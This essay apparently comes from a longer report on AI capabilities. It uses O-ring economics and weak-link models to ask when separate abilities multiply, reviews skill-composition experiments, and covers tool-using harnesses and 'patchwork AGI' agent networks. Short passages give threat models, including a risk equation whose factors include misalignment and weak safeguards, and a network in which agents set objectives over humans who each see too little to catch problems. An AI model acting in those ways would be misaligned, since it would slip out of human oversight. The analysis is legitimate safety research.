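An agent that books a trip or repairs a program has to get many steps right in a row. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and failures are independent, a 20-step job succeeds 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). At 99% per step, it succeeds 82% of the time. A test of single steps would show a gain of only four percentage points, even though the agent would finish more than twice as many jobs.

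Two abilities can also achieve more together than each adds alone when a task is a chain of steps that must all succeed. Suppose a task has twenty steps, ten needing one skill and ten needing another, and each step succeeds 95% of the time. Raising either skill to 99% lifts the success rate for the whole task from 36% to 54%. Raising both lifts it to 82%, a gain of 46 points, while the two separate gains add up to only 37.

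Multiplying the success rates of individual steps assumes that the steps fail independently, which is a strong assumption. If an agent misunderstands the whole job, it may fail many steps in the same attempt. Its failures are then concentrated in fewer attempts, and the overall success rate can be higher than the product. An early mistake can also make every later step harder, which lowers the overall rate.

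The assumption that nobody repairs a mistake matters even more. If the agent notices every failed step and can retry it once with the same chance of success, each step's success rate rises from 95% to 99.75%, and the chain of 20 steps succeeds 95% of the time. If it notices only half of its failures, the chain succeeds 59% of the time. Noticing mistakes may therefore help more than a large increase in skill at each step. It doesn't help with steps that nobody can undo, such as sending money to a thief.

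### One poor ability can cancel the rest

The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, built a theory of production on this kind of multiplication. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded in 1986 because cold weather made one of them, the rubber seals called O-rings, malfunction. In Kremer's model, expected output is

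*k*^α × (*q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ) × *nB*,

where *n* is the number of tasks, *k* is capital, α governs how much capital contributes, and *B* is the output per worker with one unit of capital if everybody works perfectly.

The important part is that the *q*s are multiplied together. Each *q* is the average share of the product's full value that remains after a particular worker does a particular task. A *q* of 0.95 could describe someone who does the task perfectly 95% of the time and ruins the product otherwise, or someone whose work is always slightly flawed and lowers the product's value by 5%.

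Quantity can't replace quality in this model, so two mediocre chefs don't make up for one good one. Kremer also shows that workers' skills are complementary, because improving one worker is worth more when the others are better. Firms with good workers therefore bid the most for another good worker, and workers of similar skill end up in the same firms. If two workers have a quality of 0.9 and two have 0.5, pairing workers of equal quality gives products of 0.81 and 0.25, for a total of 1.06, while mixed pairs give 0.45 each, for a total of 0.90.

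If AI systems work in a similar way, developers have a commercial reason to combine strong abilities. The model also implies that one poor ability limits what the others can achieve. If nineteen steps of a task each succeed 99% of the time and one succeeds 50% of the time, the whole task succeeds 41% of the time, and perfecting the nineteen would raise this only to 50%. The sprinting robot had this kind of weakness, because its record speed was of limited use without a way to stop.

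Kremer considers a variant in which workers do the tasks in order and discard faulty work before anybody adds to it. For example, Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and Rembrandt painted the face and hands only if their work was acceptable. The best workers then belong at the end, where a mistake ruins the most work. The designer of an AI system could likewise put the most reliable part, or a person, just before the step that acts on the world.

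Recent economic work on AI calls such bottlenecks weak links. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models an economy in which every task is essential and extra output from one task is a poor substitute for missing output from another. Total output in this economy can never exceed that of the scarcest task, even if machines do everything else in unlimited amounts.

A small version of their formula has two tasks with outputs *a* and *b*, and a total of 1/(1/*a* + 1/*b*). If both outputs are 1, the total is 0.5. Raising only *a* to 10 gives 0.91, and raising it to infinity gives 1. Raising both to 10 gives 5. Complementarity between the tasks explains both the limited gain from improving one and the large gain from improving both, because the weaker task limits how much the stronger one can add.

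The economic consequences could be large. Charles Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that people have about 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s but are not 100 million times more productive, because somebody still has to decide what to calculate. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports his calculation that software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so making it free would help but could not produce unlimited growth. It also reports his purely illustrative calculation in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which is half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by only 19%.

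Jones and Tonetti also simulated future economic growth. If automation continues much as it has across US business, growth in their model reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry did, incomes become infinite around 2060, but only when machines take over the last weak links. The dates deserve little confidence, partly because the historical measurements rely on asking ChatGPT which tasks machines took over and when. The general pattern of modest gains for a long time, followed by a very large one at the end, is more useful.

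Researchers disagree about whether the end of bottlenecks is far away. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' growth forecasts to this question. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model in which growth can be explosive despite bottlenecks, provided that automation spreads fast enough.

Businesses may also adopt AI in jumps. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) study workers who divide a fixed amount of time among tasks whose qualities multiply. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others, which changes the value of automating them. Automation may be profitable only if a firm automates several tasks at once, so adoption can be sudden even when the machines improve smoothly. An observer who saw sudden adoption after slow progress might wrongly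 attribute it to a breakthrough.

Even with weak links, a combined system could be harmful before it can do everything. A dangerous act may need only a few abilities, whereas GDP counts the output of a whole economy. Jones argues that weak links might slow the benefits of AI and speed up the risks, because damaging one link can break the chain. His example is a bad actor who uses an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology lab.

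The argument has some force, since a builder needs every part to work and an attacker needs only one to fail. But an attack often takes several steps too. Someone who broke into a laboratory's computers would usually need other skills and materials to cause an epidemic. The extra danger is greatest when a single failure causes most of the damage.

### Putting the factors into one equation

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, represent AI risk as a set of interacting factors: capability, autonomy, access to the outside world, persistence (how long a process keeps going), strategic competence, misalignment and weak safeguards. They accept that earlier technologies had most of these properties, but think general-purpose AI differs in how easily people can connect them.

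Sienicki and Sienicki reject Kremer's method of multiplying all the factors because any factor at zero would make the risk zero, even when harm is possible. A single brief action can do lasting harm without any persistence, and a system with no tools can still affect the world if people follow its advice. They also use different lists of factors for different dangers. The list for deliberate misuse leaves out autonomy, since a person can supply the goal and the decisions.

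Their illustrative score for each danger is

σ(*b*₀ + Σ*b*ᵢ*z*ᵢ + Σ*b*ᵢⱼ*z*ᵢ*z*ⱼ),

where the *z*s are the factors, each *b*ᵢ is the weight of one factor, and each *b*ᵢⱼ is an extra weight for a pair of factors that occur together. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) squeezes the total into a range from 0 to 1. It is nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle, so several modest changes can together cause a large rise.

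The equation's curve can make two factors look complementary even when they don't interact. Suppose each factor adds 4 to a starting total of −6 and the pair gets no extra weight. The score is then 0.002 with neither factor, 0.12 with one and 0.88 with both. The joint gain is 0.88, while the separate gains sum to 0.23, and the whole difference comes from the choice of curve.

Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge these limits and note that a positive weight for a pair doesn't guarantee a positive interaction in the final score. Nobody has measured the weights, the factors have no agreed scales, and the score is not a probability of catastrophe. The equation shows which factors might interact but provides no evidence that they do.

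### What has to hold for abilities to multiply

The effects of two abilities multiply only if each ability limits what the other can achieve at the task, as strength and speed did for the rod. No third ability can be so poor that it limits the overall result, and errors must stay small or be corrected before they spread through later steps.

The connection between the abilities also has to be fast relative to how quickly the situation gets worse. If a person took one second to carry a reading from a sensor to the rod's controller, the tilt would in theory grow by a factor of about 185,000 in that time, and in practice the rod would have fallen. If a problem doubles over a week, a person who takes a day to pass on a message lets it grow by only about 10%. Removing the person therefore creates a new ability in fast tasks but may hardly matter in slow ones. This also affects premise 4, because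 people who connect machines are an obstacle only where their delay or judgement changes the outcome.

When these conditions hold, premise 3 is sound, and a combined system can pass tests that its parts fail. But a new ability does not by itself create a new risk. For example, a controller that withstands a 1° push endangers nobody, and in a walking robot it might prevent an accident.

The rod would not meet the strict test for a new kind of risk, even if its falling or standing were dangerous. The weak, slow controller already survives small pushes, and with much more strength it would pass the 1° test. Strength and speed together therefore improve an ability the controller already had. The two keys are different because neither opens the safe on its own. Most pairs of AI abilities probably lie somewhere between these cases, and finding out where requires experiments on real systems.

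## Can one model combine skills it learned separately?

Premise 2 is that engineers can join abilities in one system. One way is to train a single model on all of them. The model then stores everything it learns in the same weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. But a model can have two skills and still fail at a task that needs both, much as someone who can drive and can read a map may get lost doing both in heavy traffic.

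A general-purpose model needs composition, the ability to solve a new task by joining skills it learned separately, because no training set can include every combination. From a list of 1,000 skills, the number of ways to choose four is

(1,000 × 999 × 998 × 997) / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) ≈ 41 billion.

There are about 41 billion ways to choose four skills from a set of 1,000. One 100-word example of each combination would take about four trillion words, and ordinary writing covers some combinations thousands of times and others never. With 10,000 skills, the number of combinations rises to about 416 trillion. A model that could handle even a tenth of those would have to combine the skills itself in most cases, because its training text could not include examples of them all.

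### The theory and the first test

*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) builds a mathematical theory around this counting argument. The theory uses a network that links each short text to every skill a reader needs to understand it. A model's competence at a skill is the share of simple questions it answers correctly about texts that need that skill. For example, a text might say that councilmen refused demonstrators a permit because "they feared violence", and the question would be who feared it. Competence at a set of four skills is the share of questions the model answers correctly about texts that need all four.

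Arora and Goyal start from scaling laws, the observation that a language model's errors in predicting the next word shrink smoothly as the model and its training data grow, rather than modeling the training process. They assume that errors on the questions shrink at the same rate, and that each text involves a random set of skills. From this they derive that competence at sets of skills improves almost as fast as competence at single skills.

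The skills a real text requires are not a random selection, though, and the result applies only to texts like those in the training data. It also concerns understanding a short text, which is very different from carrying out a plan.

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models could combine skills in new ways. A model had to write a short text on a given topic that showed several given language skills, such as a few sentences about gardening that included a metaphor and circular reasoning. After the researchers removed skills that are common in ordinary writing, GPT-4 earned full marks about 12% of the time with five skills and 8% with six.

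They estimated how many of these combinations the training data could have contained. If each of five skills appears in one text in 100, and the skills occur independently, all five appear together in one text in ten billion. By this estimate, more than a third of GPT-4's successes probably used combinations of skills and topic that it had never seen. The estimate is too high if the skills tend to occur together. They found no similar evidence for any other model they tested.

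Smaller models did much worse. In *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024) took two existing models, with 7 and 13 billion weights, and fine-tuned them (trained them further on a smaller, chosen set of examples) using texts that combined up to three skills. When asked to combine five uncommon skills, neither model earned full marks more than 3% of the time. A model would have needed about 11% to show that it was producing new combinations. Both models often managed some of the five skills, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that training on texts that combine more skills would help.

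A text can show five skills side by side without any of them depending on the others, but in most practical work, each step uses the result of the one before. Later experiments therefore used problems with a single checkable answer, and most trained the models by reinforcement learning. Here, a model attempts each problem several times without being shown how to solve it, a program marks the answers, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. In supervised fine-tuning, the model instead learns to reproduce worked solutions.

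### Good at each skill, poor at both

For *OMEGA* (2025), Sun, Hu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model with 7 billion weights, which is small by current standards, on pairs of mathematical skills. Each training problem needed only one skill from the pair. After training, the model often solved more than 69% of the single-skill problems, but its accuracy on problems that needed both skills usually rose by only a few percentage points. For one pair, finding greatest common divisors and finding the roots of polynomials, it did not rise at all.

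That pair shows how demanding the test was. The training problems included finding the highest common factor of 21,385 and 2,961 and finding the real roots of a cubic. One combined problem was to find the greatest common divisor of *x*⁵ + *x*³ − *x*² − 1 and *x*⁴ − 3*x*² − 4. The answer is *x*² + 1, which has no real roots, so a model that listed the real roots of both polynomials would find none in common. To solve the problem, the model has to realise that the method for whole numbers also works for polynomials, or else factorise both polynomials in a way that finding real roots doesn't require.

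Sun and colleagues deliberately chose problems that a model couldn't solve by applying one skill and then the other. Their result is therefore good evidence that models of this size struggle to fuse two methods into a new one, but much weaker evidence about whether models can use two methods in turn. In at least one pair, the model had also barely learned one of the skills. Its score on pattern-matching problems rose from 6% to only 22%, so it would probably have failed the combined problems even if it were good at combining skills.

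Some pairs of skills did better, and the two best gained 7.5 and 15 points on combined problems. When Sun and colleagues replaced one skill in these pairs with a similar one, the gain shrank, and when they replaced both, it often disappeared or turned into a loss. They conclude that reinforcement learning can help a model combine skills when the skills are closely related and the model has practised both enough.

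### Practice at combining

A few months later, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, reported much better results with simpler combinations. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters. One removes repeated neighbours, so that "tihess" becomes "tihes", and another adds a reversed copy to the end. The functions had meaningless names such as func_16, so a model could not guess what they did. Yuan and colleagues first fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights to teach it what each function does. They then trained copies of it in different ways and tested them on functions they had left out of this second stage.

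| Second stage of training | Two functions in a row | Three in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Under 25% | Near zero |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers to two-function problems | 15% | 2.6% at most |
| Reinforcement learning on two-function problems | 64% | About 30% |

The copy that practised only single functions got about 90% of single-function problems right. If occasional slips had been its only weakness, it would have solved about 81% of two-function problems (0.9²), but it solved fewer than 25%. Yuan and colleagues used another AI model to sort the wrong answers to three-function problems. In more than half of them, the copy had ignored the combination entirely, for example by working out one function and stopping. After reinforcement learning on two-function problems, no answers contained this error, and most of the remaining mistakes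 were slips in applying a single function.

Even after the improvement, accuracy fell faster with each added function than multiplying the success rates for each function would predict. A score of 64% on two-function problems is what a model would get if it applied each function correctly 80% of the time. At that rate, it would solve 51% of three-function problems and 41% of four-function problems, but the real scores were about 30% and 15%.

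The practice also carried over to another task, which matters more for the argument about combined systems. In the number game Countdown, players reach a target by doing arithmetic on given numbers. One model had learned the game's basic arithmetic but had practised combining skills only on strings of letters. It solved 35% of three-number puzzles, compared with 17% for a model without the string practice. A model with the string practice but no training in Countdown arithmetic solved none. Composition therefore seems to be partly a separate skill that a model can learn on one task and use on another, if it already has the component skills. If this holds more widely, developers don't need to train a model on each combination they want, and they may also get combinations they never considered.

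Yuan and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to produce good answers it could already find, as critics have argued. They allowed the original model and the trained model up to 1,024 attempts at each problem. If the critics were right, the extra attempts should have closed most of the gap between the two models. On five-function problems, the trained model's lead instead grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024.

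Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, found something similar in a setting where they knew everything the model had already learned. They trained a model to simplify strings of symbols one step at a time, then rewarded it only for correct final answers. The model first became more reliable at single steps, then began to merge several steps into valid shortcuts, which it reused on new problems. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct answers also helped at first, but progress then stalled, and many of the shortcuts it produced were invalid.

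### Some combinations are harder than others

Chaining functions tests only one shape of combination. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) compared several shapes in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* They used Countdown because the way a solution groups the numbers shows how the model combined its steps. The solution (5 + 3) × (7 − 4) = 24 is balanced, since each side of the multiplication is a small problem. The solution 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) = 24 is lopsided, with one number on the left of the first division sign and a three-number problem on the right.

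The researchers trained models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion weights on puzzles with three or four numbers. To test whether a model could build a form of solution it had never practised, they removed every puzzle whose solution had the form A ÷ B + C, or a four-number extension of it, and trained the smallest model on the rest. The model still learned to use these forms. Before training, it could write such expressions but hardly ever did so for the right puzzle.

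The models learned balanced solutions first. The table shows how often an answer was correct when its last operation was a division.

| Numbers on each side of the division | 1.5 billion weights | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two and two | 88% | 85% | 91% |
| Three on the left, one on the right | 77% | 77% | 83% |
| One on the left, three on the right | 61% | 76% | 80% |

Park and colleagues attribute the weakness in the last row to difficulty planning ahead. A language model writes from left to right, so in 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) it has to commit to dividing 8 before it has written the divisor. The explanation is plausible, but the problem shrinks in larger models. For subtraction, the 7-billion-parameter model did slightly better with the three numbers on the right than on the left (86% against 84%). Planning ahead may therefore be hard for small models but not a lasting barrier.

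Longer puzzles were also harder. With 32 attempts per puzzle, the models solved 68–75% of five-number puzzles and 41–45% of six-number puzzles, although they had not trained on either size.

Park and colleagues looked for the same pattern in a theorem prover with 32 billion weights. Among proofs that split into two parts, the harder part came second in 35% of those used to fine-tune the prover. After reinforcement learning, the harder part came second in 29% of the proofs the prover wrote for the same problems. On a new set of problems, it came second in 13% of the prover's proofs, compared with about a third of the reference proofs. The prover may have been avoiding proofs that required planning ahead. However, Park and colleagues had no copy of the prover from before reinforcement learning, so they couldn't rule out other causes.

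### Training on the parts or on the whole

These experiments don't settle whether developers should train a model on separate skills or on tasks that already combine them. He, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, using the same number of training steps for each. Their tasks involved changing stored data. A single-skill problem might be to insert 4 into the list [1, 2, 3] at position 2, counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A combined problem might continue by deleting the item at position 0 and inserting 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

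Training on single operations improved the models' performance on those operations but helped little with sequences, while training on sequences helped with both. The advantage of training on sequences was modest when a sequence repeated one operation, larger when it mixed insertions with deletions, and largest when a task split into branches whose results the model later had to combine. On these branching tasks, a model trained on single operations got nearly every step right, but its score on the whole task soon fell to almost zero as the tasks grew.

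He and colleagues explain this with an inequality,

P(failure on a combined task) ≤ *C* × ε,

where ε is the model's error rate on single-skill problems. To find *C*, take each situation that can come up, divide the number of times it is expected to arise in a combined task by its share of the single-skill training, and keep the largest ratio. *C* is normally at least as large as the number of steps. With a 2% error rate and 20 steps, the best guarantee available is a failure rate of no more than 40%. If some situation is ten times rarer in the single-skill training than in the combined task, *C* rises to at least 200 and the inequality guarantees nothing. In a branching task, the model also has to choose among several possible next steps, which never happens when it practises one step at a time. Even a perfect score on single skills then guarantees nothing about the whole.

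Inferring separate skills from success at a combined task is safer than the reverse. If a mistake in the first step always ruins the result, a model that usually completes the whole task must usually get the first step right. In a small trial with calls to outside software, He and colleagues again found that practice with several calls helped with single calls more than practice with single calls helped with several.

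*Composition-RL* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to ordinary mathematics problems by making the answer to one problem part of the next. In the paper's example, the first problem is to add up the values of *n* for which |2*n* − 7| = 3. The total, 7, is called X. The second problem is to simplify an expression in which Y, defined as 6 less than X, replaces one of the numbers. A model has to solve the first problem to learn that Y is 1.

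They trained four models on ordinary problems and on two-part problems, then tested both versions on three-part problems.

| Model size (weights) | After training on ordinary problems | After training on two-part problems |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 40% | 69% |
| 8 billion | 46% | 74% |
| 14 billion | 70% | 80% |
| 30 billion | 58% | 78% |

The middle column shows that these models, unlike the string model with single-function practice, could already solve many three-part problems without special training in combining. Ordinary mathematics problems usually need several steps, so the models had probably learned something about linking results before Xu and colleagues began. The 30-billion model may have started lower than the 14-billion one because it uses only some of its weights for each word it processes.

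The training helped only when the two problems in each pair were linked. When Xu and colleagues put the same pairs next to each other without linking them, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 24.8% on a set of standard tests, compared with 28.1% after training on ordinary problems and 30.3% after training on linked pairs. Linking also worked across subjects. A model trained on physics problems that led into mathematics problems averaged 32.6%, while one trained on mathematics and then physics averaged 29.5%.

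### Why the experiments disagree

*OMEGA* and the string experiment conflict less than they seem to. Sun and colleagues never rewarded their model for solving a combined problem, and when Yuan and colleagues trained a model in the same way, on single functions only, it failed too. Yuan and colleagues suggest that this lack of training on combined problems explains the *OMEGA* result. The string experiment also tested an easier kind of combination, applying one function after another, whereas *OMEGA* required the model to invent a method for polynomials.

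The results in *Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) are harder to reconcile with those of Yuan and colleagues. Krishnamurthy and colleagues taught a model with 1.5 billion weights to do arithmetic on 11 numbers under unfamiliar names. Some problems gave a starting number and asked for the result of several operations, and others gave the result and asked for the start. They then used reinforcement learning on chains of three to five such problems. The model improved substantially if the earlier fine-tuning had included two-part chains, but otherwise it did not improve at all, even though it had learned the separate skills. They acknowledge that this is in tension with the string experiment, where reinforcement learning taught composition without worked examples of it.

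The difficulty of the first training problems may explain much of the difference. Yuan and colleagues started reinforcement learning with two-function problems, which their model could already solve given enough attempts. Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with problems that had at least three parts. Both used methods that compare several attempts at the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails. With 16 attempts per problem, a model that succeeds 10% of the time gets at least one success on 81% of problems, compared with fewer than 2% for a model that succeeds 0.1% of the time.

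Lucky guesses may also have misled the arithmetic model during training. Its answer was always one of 11 symbols, so a random guess would be right about 9% of the time. With the eight attempts per problem that Krishnamurthy and colleagues used, guessing alone would produce at least one correct answer on about half of the problems. Training would then reinforce any faulty reasoning that came before those answers. A string of letters is much harder to guess, so a correct answer in the string experiment was better evidence that the model had combined the functions properly. Neither team tested these explanations, and the models also differed in size and earlier training.

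Training before reinforcement learning probably matters a great deal. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied this earlier training and found that their model developed new procedures only if the training had organised the single steps suitably. A model also has to notice that a task calls for combining skills, and match each skill to the right step. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) found that both were crucial even when the prompt contained worked examples.

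A model therefore combines skills most reliably when it is already good at each one and has had some reward for combining them, starting with combinations easy enough for it to solve by the right method. It is less likely to succeed when the task requires planning ahead, bringing separate branches together or inventing a new method.

Choosing between skills seems to be easier than joining them. In another experiment by Krishnamurthy and colleagues, one model learned only to work forwards from the start of a problem, one learned only to work backwards from the result, and a third learned both but picked between them at random. After reinforcement learning on longer problems, the first two solved 58% and 51%. The third learned to choose the method that suited each problem and solved 96%. Each method worked on about half of the problems, so the third model gained mostly by covering both halves.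 By the standard of premise 3, this is closer to using two abilities separately than to doing something that requires both at once.

### What passing two separate tests implies

Most of these experiments tested models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights on artificial tasks. Researchers use made-up functions so they can be sure that a model was never trained on a combination before. But the strongest models in 2026 are far more capable, and developers train them on long programming and mathematics tasks that combine many skills. Judging by the evidence from He and colleagues and from Xu and colleagues, this kind of training should make composition work.

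The mathematics results of 2026 suggest that one model can combine skills it learned separately. The full proof of an open problem cannot have been in the training data, and a long proof usually has to link many ideas in the right order. The same is true of the unpublished physics problems that GPT-6 Astra solved. These results show that frontier models can combine skills in new ways at a level that small models don't approach. It is unclear how reliably they can do this, because OpenAI's model failed to solve most of the open problems it tried, and those failures could have many causes. Outsiders also can't tell which combinations a frontier model practised in training.

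When a small model has learned two skills separately, passing a test of each is weak evidence that it can do a task needing both. The string model's score fell from about 90% to under 25% when a second function was added. It is reasonable to expect a frontier model to succeed when both skills work on text and one skill's output is simply the other's input. Even then, the two separate scores are a poor guide to how often it will succeed, particularly over many steps, so anyone worried about a particular combination should test it directly.

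A failed test is also less reassuring than it looks, because a model that lacks a dangerous combination of skills when tested could gain it through further training on something harmless. Practice on two-part problems raised the 4-billion model's score on three-part problems from 40% to 69%, and practice on strings of letters made Yuan and colleagues' model better at Countdown. The title of *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) suggests that better software around the model might have the same effect with no further training.

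Premise 2 therefore holds within a single model for skills that work on text, provided that the model's training includes some practice at combining them. None of these experiments combined a reasoning skill with a fast physical one, so they are not evidence that a model with Astra's mathematics and Ace's table tennis in the same weights could use either skill to improve the other.

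## Can abilities be combined without merging them into one model?

The other way to combine abilities under premise 2 is to connect separate programs. A general-purpose model can call a specialised program, a harness can divide one large task among many calls to the same model, and several agents can pass work to one another. Engineers already use all three methods and often mix them.

### Borrowing a skill from a tool

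A language model on its own only produces text, so it can't look up today's weather in Vienna. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) uses this example to explain a tool call. The model writes a request that names a weather function and gives Vienna as the location. The software around the model sends the request to a weather service and adds the reply to the text the model is working from. The model then uses the weather data to write its answer.

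The same steps work for much harder skills. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists tools ranging from a calculator to a scientific simulator to a whole desktop computer. A model that plays chess poorly could beat any grandmaster by sending each position to a chess program and repeating the move it gets back, though its own chess ability wouldn't improve.

*Zephyrus* (2025) shows that an agent's results can depend entirely on its tools. The researchers built an agent for weather science, then removed its tools one at a time. Without the forecasting program, it got none of the forecasting tasks right. But on some of these tasks, the agent did worse when it also had a climate simulator, because it sometimes used the simulator for short-term forecasts even though its instructions recommended the forecasting program.

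In the Virtual Lab, several specialised programs contributed to one scientific result. Researchers at Stanford University asked a team of AI agents for a better way to make a COVID-19 vaccine (Stanford University, 2025). According to *The Virtual Lab*, the project's preprint, a language model acted as lead scientist and guided others in roles such as chemist, computer scientist and critic. The agents met to discuss the plan and worked on individual tasks between meetings.

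Their design work relied on three existing programs, according to *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants*. ESM, a language model for proteins, evaluated changes to known nanobodies, small proteins that can attach to a virus. AlphaFold-Multimer modelled the resulting structures, and Rosetta refined them using physics. The team produced 92 designs. Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food* reports that the work took a few days and that two designs looked particularly promising against new strains in laboratory tests.

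None of the agents had to predict a protein's structure itself. But people chose the problem, gave high-level feedback and ran the laboratory tests, so the agents combined the abilities only in the design stage. The result also doesn't show that the agents used the three programs better than human specialists would have.

Connecting a model to specialist software takes work. *Protein Design with Agent Rosetta* (Teneggi, 2026) describes a language model that operates Rosetta, the protein-modelling software, and matches specialised AI models and human experts at designing proteins from the usual amino acids. Prompting alone often failed to make the model produce Rosetta commands, so the researchers had to build a structured environment for it.

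A model can use tools to get results it couldn't produce alone, but it also needs the judgement to ask the right question and notice a bad answer. When *VibeProteinBench* (2026) tested agents on protein design, the stronger agents stood out for keeping track of the design and checking it against the requirements before submitting it, rather than for their choice of tools. Agents also tended to set tools to do less computing, which saved time but lowered the quality of the designs.

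Speed is another limit. The 10 cm rod would fall long before a language model could write a request for each correction. But the model could start a fast controller and leave it running, so only the decision to start or stop it would be slow.

### Splitting a large task into familiar pieces

Many agents work from a running record of everything they have done. As the record grows, it looks less like the model's training data, and the model makes more mistakes, even on steps it can do well on their own.

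Alex Zhang, Souradip Chakraborty and Omar Khattab of MIT tested a way around this problem in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, released in November 2026. Their harness, called a Recursive Language Model, keeps long material outside the model's input. The model writes a short program that cuts the material into pieces, sends each piece to a fresh copy of the model and combines the replies.

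Suppose the task is to count the complaints among 50,000 customer messages. Each copy of the model labels a few messages, and the program counts those labelled as complaints. The whole task may be far larger than anything the model was trained on, but each piece is similar to its training tasks. The program can therefore handle ten times as many messages by using more copies, without a more capable model.

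Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab trained a model with 30 billion weights on short versions of six tasks, then tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. The largest increase was in a task of finding particular passages, where the texts went from at most 64,000 tokens (words or parts of words) in training to 2 to 4 million in testing. With the harness, scores on the long versions closely followed scores on the short ones. Without it, the model often did better on the short tasks but improved less on the long ones. The harness also helped a model apply a method to a new subject. For example, after training on finding texts in a similar style, the model got better at finding similar mathematics problems.

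They then compared two models on eight harder tests.

| Set-up | Average score, weaker model | Average score, stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| No harness | 22.6 | 30.5 |
| Recursive harness, no extra training | 15.3 | 46.1 |
| Harness, after practice on the short tasks | 22.3 | 48.5 |
| Harness, after practice on artificial tasks made for these tests | 25.0 | 52.9 |

The harness raised the stronger model's score by half without changing its weights, but it made the weaker model perform worse. More than half of the stronger model's gain came from a single test, which involved searching documents totaling about 456 million tokens. The model could not read them all without the harness, so the gain partly reflects access to the documents rather than better reasoning.

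Another kind of training raised the stronger model's score from 46.1 to 58.5, an average gain of 26.9%. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab had Claude Opus 5.5 study examples of each kind of test and create practice tasks that required the same method but had different content. They then fine-tuned the stronger model on about 9,500 worked solutions. Because the practice tasks were designed with the tests in mind, the result is better evidence that developers can teach a method with little training than that a model will find the method by itself.

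Joining whole tasks was harder. The researchers took 87 tasks that the newly trained model solved 97.5% of the time and linked them in chains of four, so that each answer unlocked the next task. If success on each task were independent, the model should have finished about 90% of the chains (0.975⁴), but it finished 55.2%. Only suggesting in the prompt that it hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of the whole harness lowered this to 47.2%, while training it to do so raised it to 77.5%.

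This kind of harness mostly amplifies one model's existing skills. It doesn't by itself add a different skill, such as fast physical control. But the programs that call copies of the model can call other tools in the same way, so one harness can both amplify the model's skills and add new ones. Because a harness affects what a model can do, testing the model alone or in a poor harness can badly underestimate what it will do in a better one.

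### From many services to a patchwork

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expected broad ability to come from many AI services, each with a bounded task such as translating a text or designing a machine part. Some services would coordinate others. Companies already work like this. Running a chemical plant takes knowledge of chemistry, engineering, finance and customer relations, but the specialists in each field need to know only a little about the others.

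Drexler compares AI services to tiles that cover a space of possible tasks. Similar tasks lie close together, so the system can send a new request to the nearest service. If no service covers the request, a service that builds other services creates one that does, which takes more time and computing on first use. In Drexler's view, a system that could keep extending itself in this way would already be general AI, with no single agent in charge.

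Some of Drexler's 2019 reasoning is out of date. He found it difficult to imagine what it would mean for a single system to generalise across the full diversity of human knowledge. General-purpose models have since come much closer to this, as their results in mathematics, physics and forecasting show. Specialisation therefore looks less necessary than it did then, but it may still be cheaper.

In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may first appear in a network of agents, which they call "patchwork AGI". They define AGI as a system that can do any task people routinely do, and no agent in the network would be that capable alone. Cost is central to their argument. Businesses don't want to pay for the best model when a cheaper specialist is good enough, so they create demand for many different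 agents.

Their example is a financial report. Agent A receives the request and asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D writes and runs code to find trends in the figures, and agent A summarizes the results. No agent could produce the report alone. A strong model with search and programming tools could probably do all four jobs today, so the example shows how a group can combine abilities better than it shows that a group is needed.

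Such a network depends on shared protocols, which are rules for how programs describe what they can do and exchange requests. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects models to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol connects agents to each other. Connecting 20 agents to 50 tools could take 1,000 separate pieces of software without a standard, but only 70 with one, because each agent and tool needs to support the standard only once. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of these protocols may matter as much as improvements in the agents' skills.

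People could also be part of the patchwork. A network might hire them for narrow expert tasks or physical work while the agents set the objectives and coordinate everything. This would reverse premise 4, since people would be among the parts that the machines connect rather than the ones connecting the machines. Each person might then see too little of the project to notice a problem.

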